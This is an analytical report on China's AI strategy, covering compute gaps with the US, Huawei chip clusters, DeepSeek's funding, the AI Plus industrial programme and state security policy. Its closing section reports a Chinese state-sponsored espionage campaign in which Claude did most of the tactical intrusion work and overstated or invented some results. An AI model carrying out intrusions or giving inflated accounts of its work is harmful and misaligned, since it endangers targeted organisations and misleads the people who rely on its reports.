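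Total spending is a very weak sign of which companies want AGI, because companies that say little about AGI are spending just as heavily. Tencent spent so much in the second quarter of 2026 that its free cash flow turned negative for the first time. NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* attributes this to about 51 billion yuan of advance payments for computing power. ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in 2026, half of it on AI chips, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026*. By August, a Bloomberg report put its plan at up to $70 billion.

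American companies still spend much more. By Brookings' count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports second-quarter capital spending of 67.7 billion yuan for Alibaba, 52.8 billion for Tencent and 11.4 billion for Baidu. That totals about $20 billion, or $80 billion a year at the same pace. With ByteDance's $70 billion, the four Chinese companies would spend about $150 billion, a little under a quarter of the American total.

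### Ten times less compute, or a hundred

The gap in compute is wider than the gap in money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference at Tsinghua University that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, as eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek believes it has achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of their compute, which falls within Lin's range.

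Chinese companies get less computing power for their money, which explains part of the difference. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar as Huawei's newest chip. If American companies also spend a little over four times as much, they gain roughly fifteen times as much compute a year. This figure is rough because some of the money goes on buildings and Chinese companies also buy and rent Nvidia chips. But it isn't far from Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate that the United States has nine to twelve times China's total AI compute.

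Lin's upper figure of a hundred is harder to explain by money and chip prices. Liang says another cause is that China divides its compute among too many companies. In the minutes, he says that America has perhaps three serious developers of foundation models (the large general models that others build on), while China has "far too many", all doing the same thing. He expects three or four to survive. If America has ten times China's compute, and a Chinese laboratory gets a third as large a share of its country's compute as an American one does, the American laboratory has thirty times as much. Mergers could therefore give the survivors much more compute without any new foreign chips, and the Chinese government could speed up those mergers if it wanted to.

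Estimates of how far Chinese models trail depend partly on which American models they are compared with. The December 2026 press report put them six months behind, while Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind in the minutes and hoped to cut this to between three and six months. Tang warned in January that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep some of their best models to themselves. At the same conference, researchers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

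### Replacing 100,000 Nvidia chips

Because good chips are scarce, a large Chinese training cluster might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The ratio follows from the chips' processing power, 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the B200 and 752 trillion for the 910C. The other figures in the table are calculated from specifications and price estimates collected by Blablová and Rahman. The last row assumes, purely for illustration, that each chip fails on average once in five years.

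| | 100,000 Nvidia B200s | 300,000 Huawei 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power (billion billion operations per second) | 225 | 226 |
| Cost of the chips | about $3.5 billion | about $7.8 billion |
| Power used by the chips | 100 megawatts | 210 megawatts |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 800,000 | 960,000 |
| Average time between chip failures | 26 minutes | 9 minutes |

The Huawei cluster costs more than twice as much, not counting buildings, cooling or the extra cables and switches. It also uses twice the electricity, though this is probably the easiest problem for China to solve. The extra 110 megawatts is less than half a percent of China's 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025.

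Reliability is a harder problem. The chips in a training run wait for one another, so one failure can stall the whole run until engineers replace the chip and restart from a saved copy, and they lose more work the more often this happens. More chips also mean more traffic between them and longer waits. The table assumes that Huawei's chips are as reliable as Nvidia's, but Blablová and Rahman report that they tend to have more defects and that developers complain of frequent crashes in Huawei's software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

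The Huawei cluster has more total memory bandwidth, so the same 300,000 chips could serve users quite well even though they would make a poor training cluster.

RAND's figure is now out of date. By Epoch AI's numbers, Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion, so replacing 100,000 B300s would take 675,000 Ascend 950s. That is almost two-thirds of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This ratio isn't strictly comparable with RAND's, which was for 16-bit operations, because companies use 4-bit operations mostly to run models. But the gap is growing, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. It doesn't expect a Huawei chip to come close to the B200 until late 2028.

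Huawei's answer is to connect more chips, with 8,192 in its new SuperPoD compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. In the minutes, Liang considers the system comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price, and says the main problem is making enough systems. But he was trying to reassure investors who asked repeatedly about training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI is more doubtful, because data passing between distant chips shares links that may be congested, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to tell how much this matters.

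### Where an extra chip would go

The scarcity explanation predicts that Chinese companies would use additional chips to train larger models, but they use most of their existing chips to run models for users. Lin said that serving daily demand took the vast majority of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others were putting theirs into next-generation research. GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026) quotes Wu as saying that nearly all of Alibaba's server cards were in use by May. ByteDance was handling over 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by October 2025, compared with 43 trillion at Google. The three million Nvidia cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered a year later were also mainly for running models.

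Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei predicted too much computing power, not too little, but so far he has been wrong. He made the prediction to a group of programming contestants in November 2025, according to a transcript that Huawei released (Caixin Global, 2025).

The first new chips at Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent would probably go toward clearing a backlog of customers. A company that serves users first may still want to build AGI. American companies also used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, according to RAND, and income from users helps pay for the next model. The job a company gives its new chips also doesn't reliably show where it has added capacity. If ByteDance uses 10,000 new H200s for training and moves older Nvidia chips to its chatbot, most of the added capacity may have gone to the chatbot.

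DeepSeek is the company most likely to use extra chips to build larger models, since it has little interest in consumers. In the minutes, Liang says that the world's largest models have about 800 billion active parameters (those used to produce each token), while China's best have tens of billions. DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, and Liang says it could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all of its new funding on compute.

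As a rule of thumb, a training run takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 80 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations, and training one with 800 billion on the same data takes about 10²⁶. If DeepSeek's chips are as good as H100s and run at 40% of their theoretical speed, the larger run would occupy all of them for about five months. But developers usually train larger models on more data. With ten times as much data, the larger run would take about 10²⁷ operations and last about four years.

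Of the possible uses for more chips, Chinese researchers disagree most about research experiments. Lin thinks a lack of compute for risky research is his company's main disadvantage. Liang says that exploratory work needs very few chips and that ideas are the scarce resource. DeepSeek employees spend no more than half their time on mandatory tasks and can spend the rest on their own projects if compute is available. Both men may be right, if a new idea takes little compute to try on a small model but a lot to confirm on a large one. Their disagreement would matter less if Liang's plan for self-improving AI worked, because AI models would then do much of the research and every additional chip would be like hiring another researcher. That would give China's leaders a much stronger reason to pool chips than they have now.

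DeepSeek has since become able to afford more compute. In October 2026 it raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), twice its initial target, and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that it is spending more on data centres. The scarcity explanation fits DeepSeek well but only partly fits the big internet companies, which have a much larger share of China's chips.

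### Would cheap, open models survive abundance?

Chinese companies are known for models that need little compute and that anyone can download. Brookings attributes the efficiency partly to a shortage of chips and partly to government policy. DeepSeek's V3.2 saved compute by attending to only part of a long text at a time, and Moonshot built 4-bit numbers into training. Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, because the Chinese companies also publish real technical advances.

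*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for a connection between export controls and openness. It counts how often developers copied public language-model code to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, copies rose by 0.143 per project per week for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward research on using less compute.

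The difference is real but small, about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. It also measures developers' interest in open code, not companies' decisions to release models. China was already promoting open-source software before the 2022 controls, including in its previous five-year plan. The shift toward research on efficiency is better evidence that scarcity mattered.

Chinese AI companies would probably keep using efficient training methods if they had more chips. A method that halves the cost of training is just as useful to a company with ten times as many chips, because the company can use it to train a bigger model. But companies might put less effort into finding the next such method. Liang says American companies neglect costs because they can afford to.

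Openness depends more on how each company makes its money. Fortune (2026) contrasts ByteDance, which has China's most popular chatbot and has largely kept its models closed, with Alibaba, which also has plenty of compute but gives its Qwen models away and sells cloud services. DeepSeek releases its models for free and earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay to use them on its servers. A company that led the world would have more to lose by giving its best model away, and American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed. Xi called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in July 2026, but in October Beijing proposed licensing exports of some of the largest models. More chips would therefore threaten openness more than efficiency.

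### Do ambitious companies move the leadership?

AI founders have good access to officials. Liang has met Li Qiang and Xi, and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, helped chair the event where the Bank of China announced its trillion yuan of AI finance. In both cases, the policies that followed were mainly about applications and industry. Access doesn't guarantee favour either. As ChinaTalk's Skeptic recalls, an earlier premier praised Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2013, and regulators later targeted the company in their crackdown on technology firms.

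The idea of self-improving AI did reach the leadership's own press. The Party journal *Qiushi* published its warning about an "intelligence explosion" eight months after Luo's speech at the Zhongguancun Forum. But American companies were making similar claims much more loudly, so Chinese founders may have had little influence on the warning.

State investment in DeepSeek is the best evidence that a founder's ambition has won official support. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund joined the 2026 round after Liang had told investors that AGI came before short-term profit. According to The Decoder, it was the only outside investor to buy its stake directly and keep voting rights. The state fund may have invested because it shares Liang's goal, or because it wants a say in a company that has become important to the country. The size of its stake might help show which,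 but Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside investors. Liang also told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", which ChinaTalk interprets as a promise to manage the company's money carefully rather than a literal claim.

The government's other powers mostly restrict the companies. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. DeepSeek's named investors are all Chinese or based in China, though this could be Liang's preference as much as the government's. Regulators can also delay products. In 2023 the internet regulator made Baidu wait months to open its Ernie chatbot to the public. These powers make it harder for a company to pursue AGI independently. But a striking model could still change leaders'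 minds, since officials would probably see it before anyone else.

So far, the state has influenced the companies most clearly, and nothing comparable has happened in the other direction. Liang told investors that he buys Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips" elsewhere. DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips, and the two companies are developing programming tools for them, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). DeepSeek is therefore spending part of its limited budget on self-reliance, although its stated purpose is AGI.

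The distribution of chips is a good test of whether the state has adopted DeepSeek's goal of reaching AGI. According to the minutes, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. Epoch AI rates a 950 at about half an H100, so the allocation equals about 8,000 H100s, less than a tenth of xAI's cluster in Memphis. Liang says his competitors need the chips more, and he may not have asked for many. But if officials wanted DeepSeek to reach AGI, they could have pressed Huawei to serve it first, and there is no sign that they did.

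## How much of the strategy do industrial goals explain?

The internet companies that got more of Huawei's chips than DeepSeek include firms that rent computing power to other businesses, so the allocation makes sense if Beijing cares more about industry than about AGI. On the industrial account, China's leaders want AI to raise productivity, keep Chinese manufacturing strong and end the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. They would want these things even if chips were plentiful, so lifting the export controls would speed up the strategy without changing its aims.

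The industrial account treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* cites *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the Taiwanese entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, as the best expression of this view. Lee argues that after a scientific breakthrough, the advantage passes from a few elite researchers to the many engineers who find uses for it. A country with more factories and engineers than any other could therefore gain more from using AI widely than from owning the best model. Lee also thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. The article warns against assuming that the Chinese government shares his view of AGI, though the industrial account doesn't depend on whether it does.

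Xi emphasizes manufacturing. On 20 January 2026 he told ministers and provincial leaders that advanced manufacturing was the backbone of a modern industrial system, and that they should not throw away China's strengths in traditional industries out of love for new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) also quotes him calling AI an "epoch-making" transformation. That phrase does not appear in the *Qiushi* text of the speech, though he does say there that AI is changing how people produce, live, study and work.

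### Six fields and a 90% target

AI Plus is named after Internet Plus, a 2015 programme for moving ordinary business online, in which AI was only the eleventh item. AI Plus covers six fields, listed here with examples from Geopolitechs' translation.

| Field | What the State Council asks for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, better datasets, a shorter path from laboratory to product |
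| Industry | AI in design, production and services, companies built around AI, smarter farm machinery |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, digital assistants and companions |
| Social well-being | AI tutors, health assistants, care for the elderly, training for workers |
| Governance | City management, government services, disaster prevention, monitoring of online information |
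| Global cooperation | Open-source models, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

China aims for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also aims to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and society by 2035, but sets no numerical target for that goal.

The State Council did not define the adoption rate. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney (USSC) found no guidance on how officials would measure it, and commentators interpret it differently. Geopolitechs takes the 70% to be a share of China's population. Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), a Chinese technology press article, takes the 90% to mean nearly every industry and organisation and most individuals. American Affairs applies both numbers to the integration of AI within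 the six fields.

The wording most closely describes a count of devices and software in use. The terminals include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so the rate could rise a lot as people replace their old phones, without any factory becoming more productive.

AI Plus covers developing better AI as well as using existing AI. A later part of the document calls for work on basic theory, several competing approaches to model design, more efficient training, better AI chips and "ultra-large" computing clusters.

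### Ministries, cities and state firms

The State Council left most of the detail to other government bodies. In January 2026 the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies issued a programme for manufacturing. By 2027 they want factories to be using three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial AI agents, with 500 demonstration projects in industries such as steel, cars and pharmaceuticals. Progress on these targets is easier to measure than an adoption rate, but American Affairs advises treating them, too, as signs of priority, because local officials decide how to carry them out.

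Local officials win promotion partly through visible achievements in sectors the central government favours, so cities compete for AI companies. Many offer compute vouchers, which usually cover 30% to 60% of a company's bill for renting chips. The NDRC, the planning ministry, began encouraging vouchers in December 2023. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, has offered up to $1.1 million. The city of Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of using Chinese chips and 30% for foreign ones.

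Hangzhou also offers companies 1 million yuan for releasing an open-source model and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

State firms are supposed to be early customers. In his March 2026 work report, Premier Li urged them to open their industrial systems to new technology, according to The Star's *China to put state-owned firms, capital to work nurturing tech champions* (2026). Trivium China (2026) reports that in June MIIT and the agency that supervises state firms started a campaign to put humanoid robots to work in industry. That month, officials also criticized private internet companies' business practices and demanded that they turn from consumer products to national industrial goals, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. This criticism is good evidence that the government's priority is industry in particular, because popular apps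 would have satisfied a government that wanted any kind of AI adoption.

By the end of 2025 China had more than 35,000 basic "smart factories", over 7,000 advanced ones and more than 230 in the top official grade, according to a Xinhua report summarised by Chinascope. These counts don't measure how much more the factories produce.

### Too few workers and too few jobs

VandeHei points out that China's population has fallen for four years in a row, and that the country has nearly as many people over 60 as the entire US population. In his speech of 20 January, Xi picked out two changes for officials to watch: the progress of AI, and the shift to a shrinking population with fewer children and more old people. He called such changes closely connected. AI Plus makes part of the connection explicit by promoting AI in hard-to-fill jobs and elderly care.

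Many young people, by contrast, cannot find work. In October 2026, the urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 17.2%, according to UDN's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). It was down from 18.9% in August, when many of the year's graduates were looking for their first jobs. UDN's *中國9月青年失業率回落至18% 仍較去年同期高* (2026) puts the graduating class at a record 12.7 million. The rate for people aged 30 to 59 was 3.9%, and the overall urban rate was 5.1%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

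AI that replaces junior office workers would help with the labour shortage of the 2040s but worsen the current shortage of jobs for graduates. VandeHei writes that China isn't very worried about white-collar job losses, but official documents show some concern. Under AI Plus, officials must assess the risk to employment from AI applications and steer innovation toward fields that create many jobs. A national employment plan includes AI skills training for graduates. These measures don't guarantee enough jobs, and officials have set no limit on how many jobs AI may eliminate.

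Demand is also weak. In *China doesn't want to catch up with the US in tech*, John Liu of CNN (2026) describes a persistent property crisis and low consumer confidence, and notes that in March the government set its lowest growth target since it began publishing targets. AI in factories mostly increases supply, which China already has in abundance. The consumption part of AI Plus is meant to increase demand, but it offers households new products without giving them more money to spend.

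Ageing gives China a strong economic reason to automate. Youth unemployment and weak demand are reasons to want growth, which AI may or may not bring. All three problems would be just as pressing if Chinese companies could buy any Nvidia chip.

### "Extraordinary measures"

At a Politburo study session on future industries on 30 January 2026, Xi told officials to use "extraordinary measures" to solve, as soon as possible, the "chokepoint" (卡脖子) problems that hold these industries back. This wording comes from the full speech, which *Qiushi* published on 1 June, according to Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published* (2026). The official readout, which CSIS has translated, left out the phrase "extraordinary measures".

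He doesn't name chips, but the draft Five-Year Plan sent to the legislature in March promised extraordinary measures for semiconductors, industrial machinery and advanced materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *China seeks to enhance rare earth advantages, take 'extraordinary measures'*. Trivium China's *Xi identifies chips, aerospace, and biomedicine as "pillar industries"* (2026) reports that Xi had also listed all three as "emerging pillar" industries in December 2025.

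He does not mention AGI either. He names the main priorities for the next five years as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G mobile networks. This list fits the industrial account, but embodied AI is ambiguous. According to American Affairs, Chinese researchers who favour it tend to think that machines learning from the physical world will reach AGI sooner than larger language models. Officials could therefore fund humanoid robots because they want better factories or because they share that theory.

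The state pays for self-reliance partly through its semiconductor fund, the "Big Fund", which buys stakes in chip companies. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article by Rebecca Arcesati for the Berlin think tank MERICS, cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional chip subsidies. Banks are also lending more. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina's forum that in March some large banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. Small and medium-sized technology firms already owed banks 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025.

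The rest of the money comes from the stock market. In his January speech Xi asked for long-term capital to be invested early, in small companies and in "hard technology". Ningrong Liu sees the successful 2026 listings of the memory-chip maker ChangXin and the robot maker Unitree as proof that Beijing can deliberately raise money for such companies.

In September MIIT and the NDRC published a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that put chips first among its industrial tasks. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports a revenue target of 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, about 10 trillion more than now. The ministries want the chips for telecommunications, aerospace and consumer devices as well as for AI. A government with no interest in AGI would still have good reasons to invest in chips, so the size of China's chip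 budget is weak evidence about its plans for AI.

### Scarce chips in idle data centres

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China treats the national computing network, which sends work to underused data centres, as a response to the export controls. In the DigiChina forum, she groups it with two other Five-Year Plan policies: tighter central control over where local governments build data centres, and a push to move organisations onto public clouds. All three get more work out of chips that China already has.

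Much of China's cloud capacity sits idle. Schaefer cites an estimate from a state-backed research institute that the country's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with 60% in the United States. Small data centres owned by individual agencies and state firms can't keep their chips as busy as the large cloud companies can. Schaefer argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, which has become an engineering problem, but can quickly improve how the country uses its infrastructure.

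Scarcity is only part of the explanation, though. When the NDRC launched the network in 2022, with eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, it was also matching demand in coastal cities with the cheap land, cool weather and plentiful electricity of the western provinces. The government would have wanted to stop waste even if chips had been abundant. Tom's Hardware mentions a plan, reported in July 2025, to sell surplus computing capacity from partly idle data centres.

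Schaefer expects a better-coordinated system to serve China well whatever happens to the export controls. Her argument shows that the chip shortage affects Beijing's methods, and it explains why the plan gives so much space to efficiency. But it doesn't show that the shortage caused Beijing's interest in industrial uses of AI.

### Following the money

Published figures for chips and data centres are far larger than any labelled as AGI research. The figures cover different kinds of money over different periods, so adding them together would be misleading.

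| Purpose | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $47 billion | Third round of the Big Fund, invested over several years |
| Chips | Up to 500 billion yuan (about $75 billion) | Planned subsidies, from a press report |
| Data centres and the chips in them | About $150 billion a year | Spending by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at 2026 rates |
| AI companies | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | National AI Industry Investment Fund, before provincial contributions |
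| AI of all kinds, including chips and robots | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Finance promised by the Bank of China |
| Compute vouchers | 10 billion yuan over four years | Hangzhou's programme alone |
| Robots | No separate total | Included in bank finance, local funds and company budgets |
| AGI research | No separate total | Included, if anywhere, in the rows above |

The lack of a spending total for robots or AGI doesn't mean that China spends little on either. According to VandeHei, Chinese factories received more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024.

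The closest thing to a state budget for AGI research is the $300 million "AI megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan. That is less than 1% of the Big Fund's third round, and much of it may have been unrelated to AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence also has public support, but its budget doesn't appear in any of these totals. DeepSeek, whose founder says AGI comes first, raised about 150 billion yuan in its two 2026 funding rounds. That is 2.5 times the size of the national AI fund, which invested in the first round.

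The company figures are the most reliable, because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed and publish their capital spending every quarter. But ByteDance is private, and its share, nearly half of the $150 billion, is based on a press report about its plans. Most of the state figures are promises or upper limits. Bank loans are particularly hard to interpret, since borrowers must repay them and some would have got the money without any government policy. The rows also overlap, so a server that Alibaba buys from a subsidised chipmaker with help from a city's voucher could appear in three of them.

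A bigger difficulty is that spending on AGI research need not be listed separately. A company that trains a very large model records the cost as chips, electricity and salaries. China's total research spending has passed 3.9 trillion yuan, according to Ningrong Liu, and 1% of that would pay for a substantial AGI programme without standing out in the totals. In the United States, private investors paid for the giant training clusters, so the federal budget would probably also suggest little government interest in AGI. The comparison is good evidence that the Chinese state has no large, openly labelled AGI programme, but it can't show how much data-centre spending goes towards AGI.

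### Waste, hype and the 90% target

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment predicted within days of AI Plus's publication that it would fail. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025), he argues that Internet Plus worked because investors had plenty of money and the technology was ready. A food-delivery company only needed cash to find customers and hire riders, but fitting AI to a hospital's records, rules and routines takes months or years of development that someone has to fund. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in early 2025, to $4.7 billion in the second quarter, its lowest in a decade. Singer doubted that indebted local governments could make up the difference.

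Money has since returned to part of the industry. Triolo lists share sales by several AI chip designers and by the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and DeepSeek raised more in October 2026 than it sought. This counters only half of Singer's argument, because the new money went mostly to companies that make chips, robots and models. Firms that would adapt AI for users such as provincial hospitals may be as short of funds as before.

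Synced responds differently, arguing that agents will become good enough to spread by themselves. It cites a finding by the research group METR that the length of task an AI agent can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR has since measured a faster pace. Better agents would need less adaptation, but a hospital would still have to connect them to its records and decide who is responsible for their mistakes.

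The USSC points to China's decent record with ten-year plans. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme from 2015, helped the country lead in electric cars, advanced trains and renewable power, but its results in aircraft and integrated circuits were more mixed. That record is a good reason to expect AI-equipped cars and machinery to spread quickly, but it gives less reason to expect China to solve its chip problem on schedule.

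Arcesati is more concerned with how anyone could tell whether China has met its targets than with whether it meets them. She describes the 70% and 90% figures as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts, and suggests that output per worker would be a better measure of success than the number of robots. She also finds a "techno-solutionist" streak in the leadership, which hopes AI will help with problems as varied as crime, ageing and climate change. Meanwhile, she notes, cash-strapped local governments are rushing to join in, and many AI companies are struggling to make a profit.

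Xi shares some of these worries. In January he told officials to compare the costs and returns of infrastructure and not to build so far ahead of demand that they wasted money. Ten days later he warned them against copying each other's projects and burning cash. He also criticised a vicious circle in which "numbers produce officials and officials produce numbers" (数字出官、官出数字). An undefined adoption rate seems likely to encourage this, since a province can choose whatever definition puts it above 90%.

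Governments often fail at things they badly want, so the failure of AI Plus would not prove that the leaders were insincere about it. The vague targets are a bigger problem for the industrial account, because leaders who mainly wanted productivity could have set a productivity target. The vouchers, the bonuses for industrial products and the pressure on state firms are better evidence of the leaders' priorities, since they cost money or give somebody a specific job.

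### Older than the export controls

China's leaders favoured practical uses of AI before they were short of chips, so the shortage can't explain why they first did so. American Affairs traces this preference to Internet Plus in 2015, the first national policy document to mention AI, which emphasised putting AI into cars, factories and homes.

Scarcity could still explain why the priority lasted after ChatGPT. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The export controls, ChatGPT and several years of falling house prices all came between the two plans, so the increase fits either explanation.

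The electronics plan of September 2026 is harder to explain by industrial goals alone, because it supports AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. If Beijing cared only about spreading AI through industry, it would seem more likely to support many medium-sized sites. A company could train a very large model on 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. By Epoch AI's rating, they would have about as much processing power as 150,000 Nvidia H100s, one and a half times as much as xAI's Memphis cluster had when it opened in 2024.

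But a cluster of that size would also serve industry. It could run agents for thousands of factories when it wasn't training anything, and a better model would make those agents more useful. It would also be an enormous order for a Chinese chipmaker, which is reason enough to include it in a plan for electronics manufacturing. China would want such clusters, and good models to run on them, whether it was pursuing industrial goals or AGI. The two explanations differ on which purpose would take priority if they conflicted, for example if a single training run needed chips that paying customers were already using. There is no public record of Beijing making companies give up chips for such a training run.

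Industrial goals explain most of what the state visibly does with AI, including its preference for Chinese chips in publicly funded data centres and its limits on H200 imports. They explain less well why the national AI fund wanted a vote in DeepSeek, a company so committed to AGI, though cheap open models are useful to manufacturers too. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet settled on one approach to developing AI and is supporting several. That would make sense for leaders who care mainly about industry but want to be prepared if AGI arrives. Industrial goals also don't explain all of AI Plus, under which the State Council wants AI to help "safeguard and shape national security" and to monitor information online.

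## How much do cyber and domestic security goals explain?

The Communist Party has reasons to want powerful AI that have little to do with industry or AGI. According to the security explanation, its leaders want AI for spying abroad, defending Chinese computer networks and controlling what people in China read and write. They also fear that foreign governments or domestic opponents will use AI against them. They would want and fear the same things even if China had plenty of chips.

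The State Council's white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), suggests how the Party ranks its concerns. One heading promises to put political security first. The paper's list of goals for security work starts with protecting the Party's rule and the socialist system, and ends with keeping new fields of technology safe. VandeHei thinks the regime worries most that AI could turn against it. He adds that angry, jobless young people with powerful AI tools would threaten the regime's power.

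### Networks, backups and cameras

The 2026 Five-Year Plan sets the goal of making China a "cyber superpower" (网络强国), one of five kinds of superpower it lists. In DigiChina's forum, Mei Danowski of the research group Natto Thoughts describes the plan's cybersecurity section as mostly about defence. It calls for security reviews for critical infrastructure, new assessments of cloud services, better protection for industrial control systems and, for the first time in a five-year plan, backup and disaster-recovery systems. It also promotes "secure and reliable" products, which Danowski takes to mean fewer foreign ones.

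None of this requires a leading AI model. A power company with good backups can recover from an attack whether a person or an AI system carried it out. But the government would probably not describe its offensive hacking in a published plan, so the plan is weak evidence of how much it wants AI for cyberattacks.

Lawmakers have taken a similar approach to AI, both promoting and supervising it. According to Huanqiu's *促进人工智能健康发展* (2026), the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support basic AI theory, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure. The same article calls for risk monitoring and security supervision, and the law backs using AI in cyber defence.

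Surveillance cameras and the "Qinglang" (clean and bright) campaigns against unwelcome online content, which began in 2016, predate the American export controls. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists public safety and law enforcement among the areas AI Plus covers. Such security work gives the state a reason to want many chips for running models, but not to link a hundred thousand of them in one training cluster.

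### What the internet regulator tests

Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk in mid-2026 that before releasing a model in China, a company must run a set of tests and submit the results to the internet regulator, the CAC. The company also gives officials accounts to query the model, though historically it has not had to hand over the model itself. The approvals that delayed models in 2023 have since become more like registration, but they still take employees many hours.

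Most of that time goes on political and social content. The required tests did not cover hacking when Sheehan described them, though he expected the CAC to add it. One early sign of this was that MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code during a campaign to clean up AI applications. Sheehan thought China was better prepared than the United States for a model that could hack, because Chinese companies already know which agency to go to.

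Regulators designed the system to keep forbidden opinions out of chatbots, and a model capable of dangerous hacking could apparently pass it. One ChinaTalk contributor notes that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both came out after Mythos, seemingly without close scrutiny. Officials began to address this gap in late July. The NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up work on an AI law, and the standards agency ordered a compulsory security standard for AI agents, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

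### Spying with an American model

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic, which had detected the campaign in September, estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call the campaign the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

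Anthropic expressed high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. Its evidence about the activity is fairly direct, because it could see what users did with its own product, but outsiders have more difficulty judging its evidence about who was responsible. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which gives it a reason to publicise such a case. Woodward and Rogoyski accept the attribution but complain that AI companies, which need enormous sums from investors, mix product releases with frightening announcements about cybersecurity.

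Other analysts doubted that the campaign was technically advanced. Most of the hackers' tools were simple and freely available, but the way they organised the work and the amount of it the AI did were new. Claude also overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its output.

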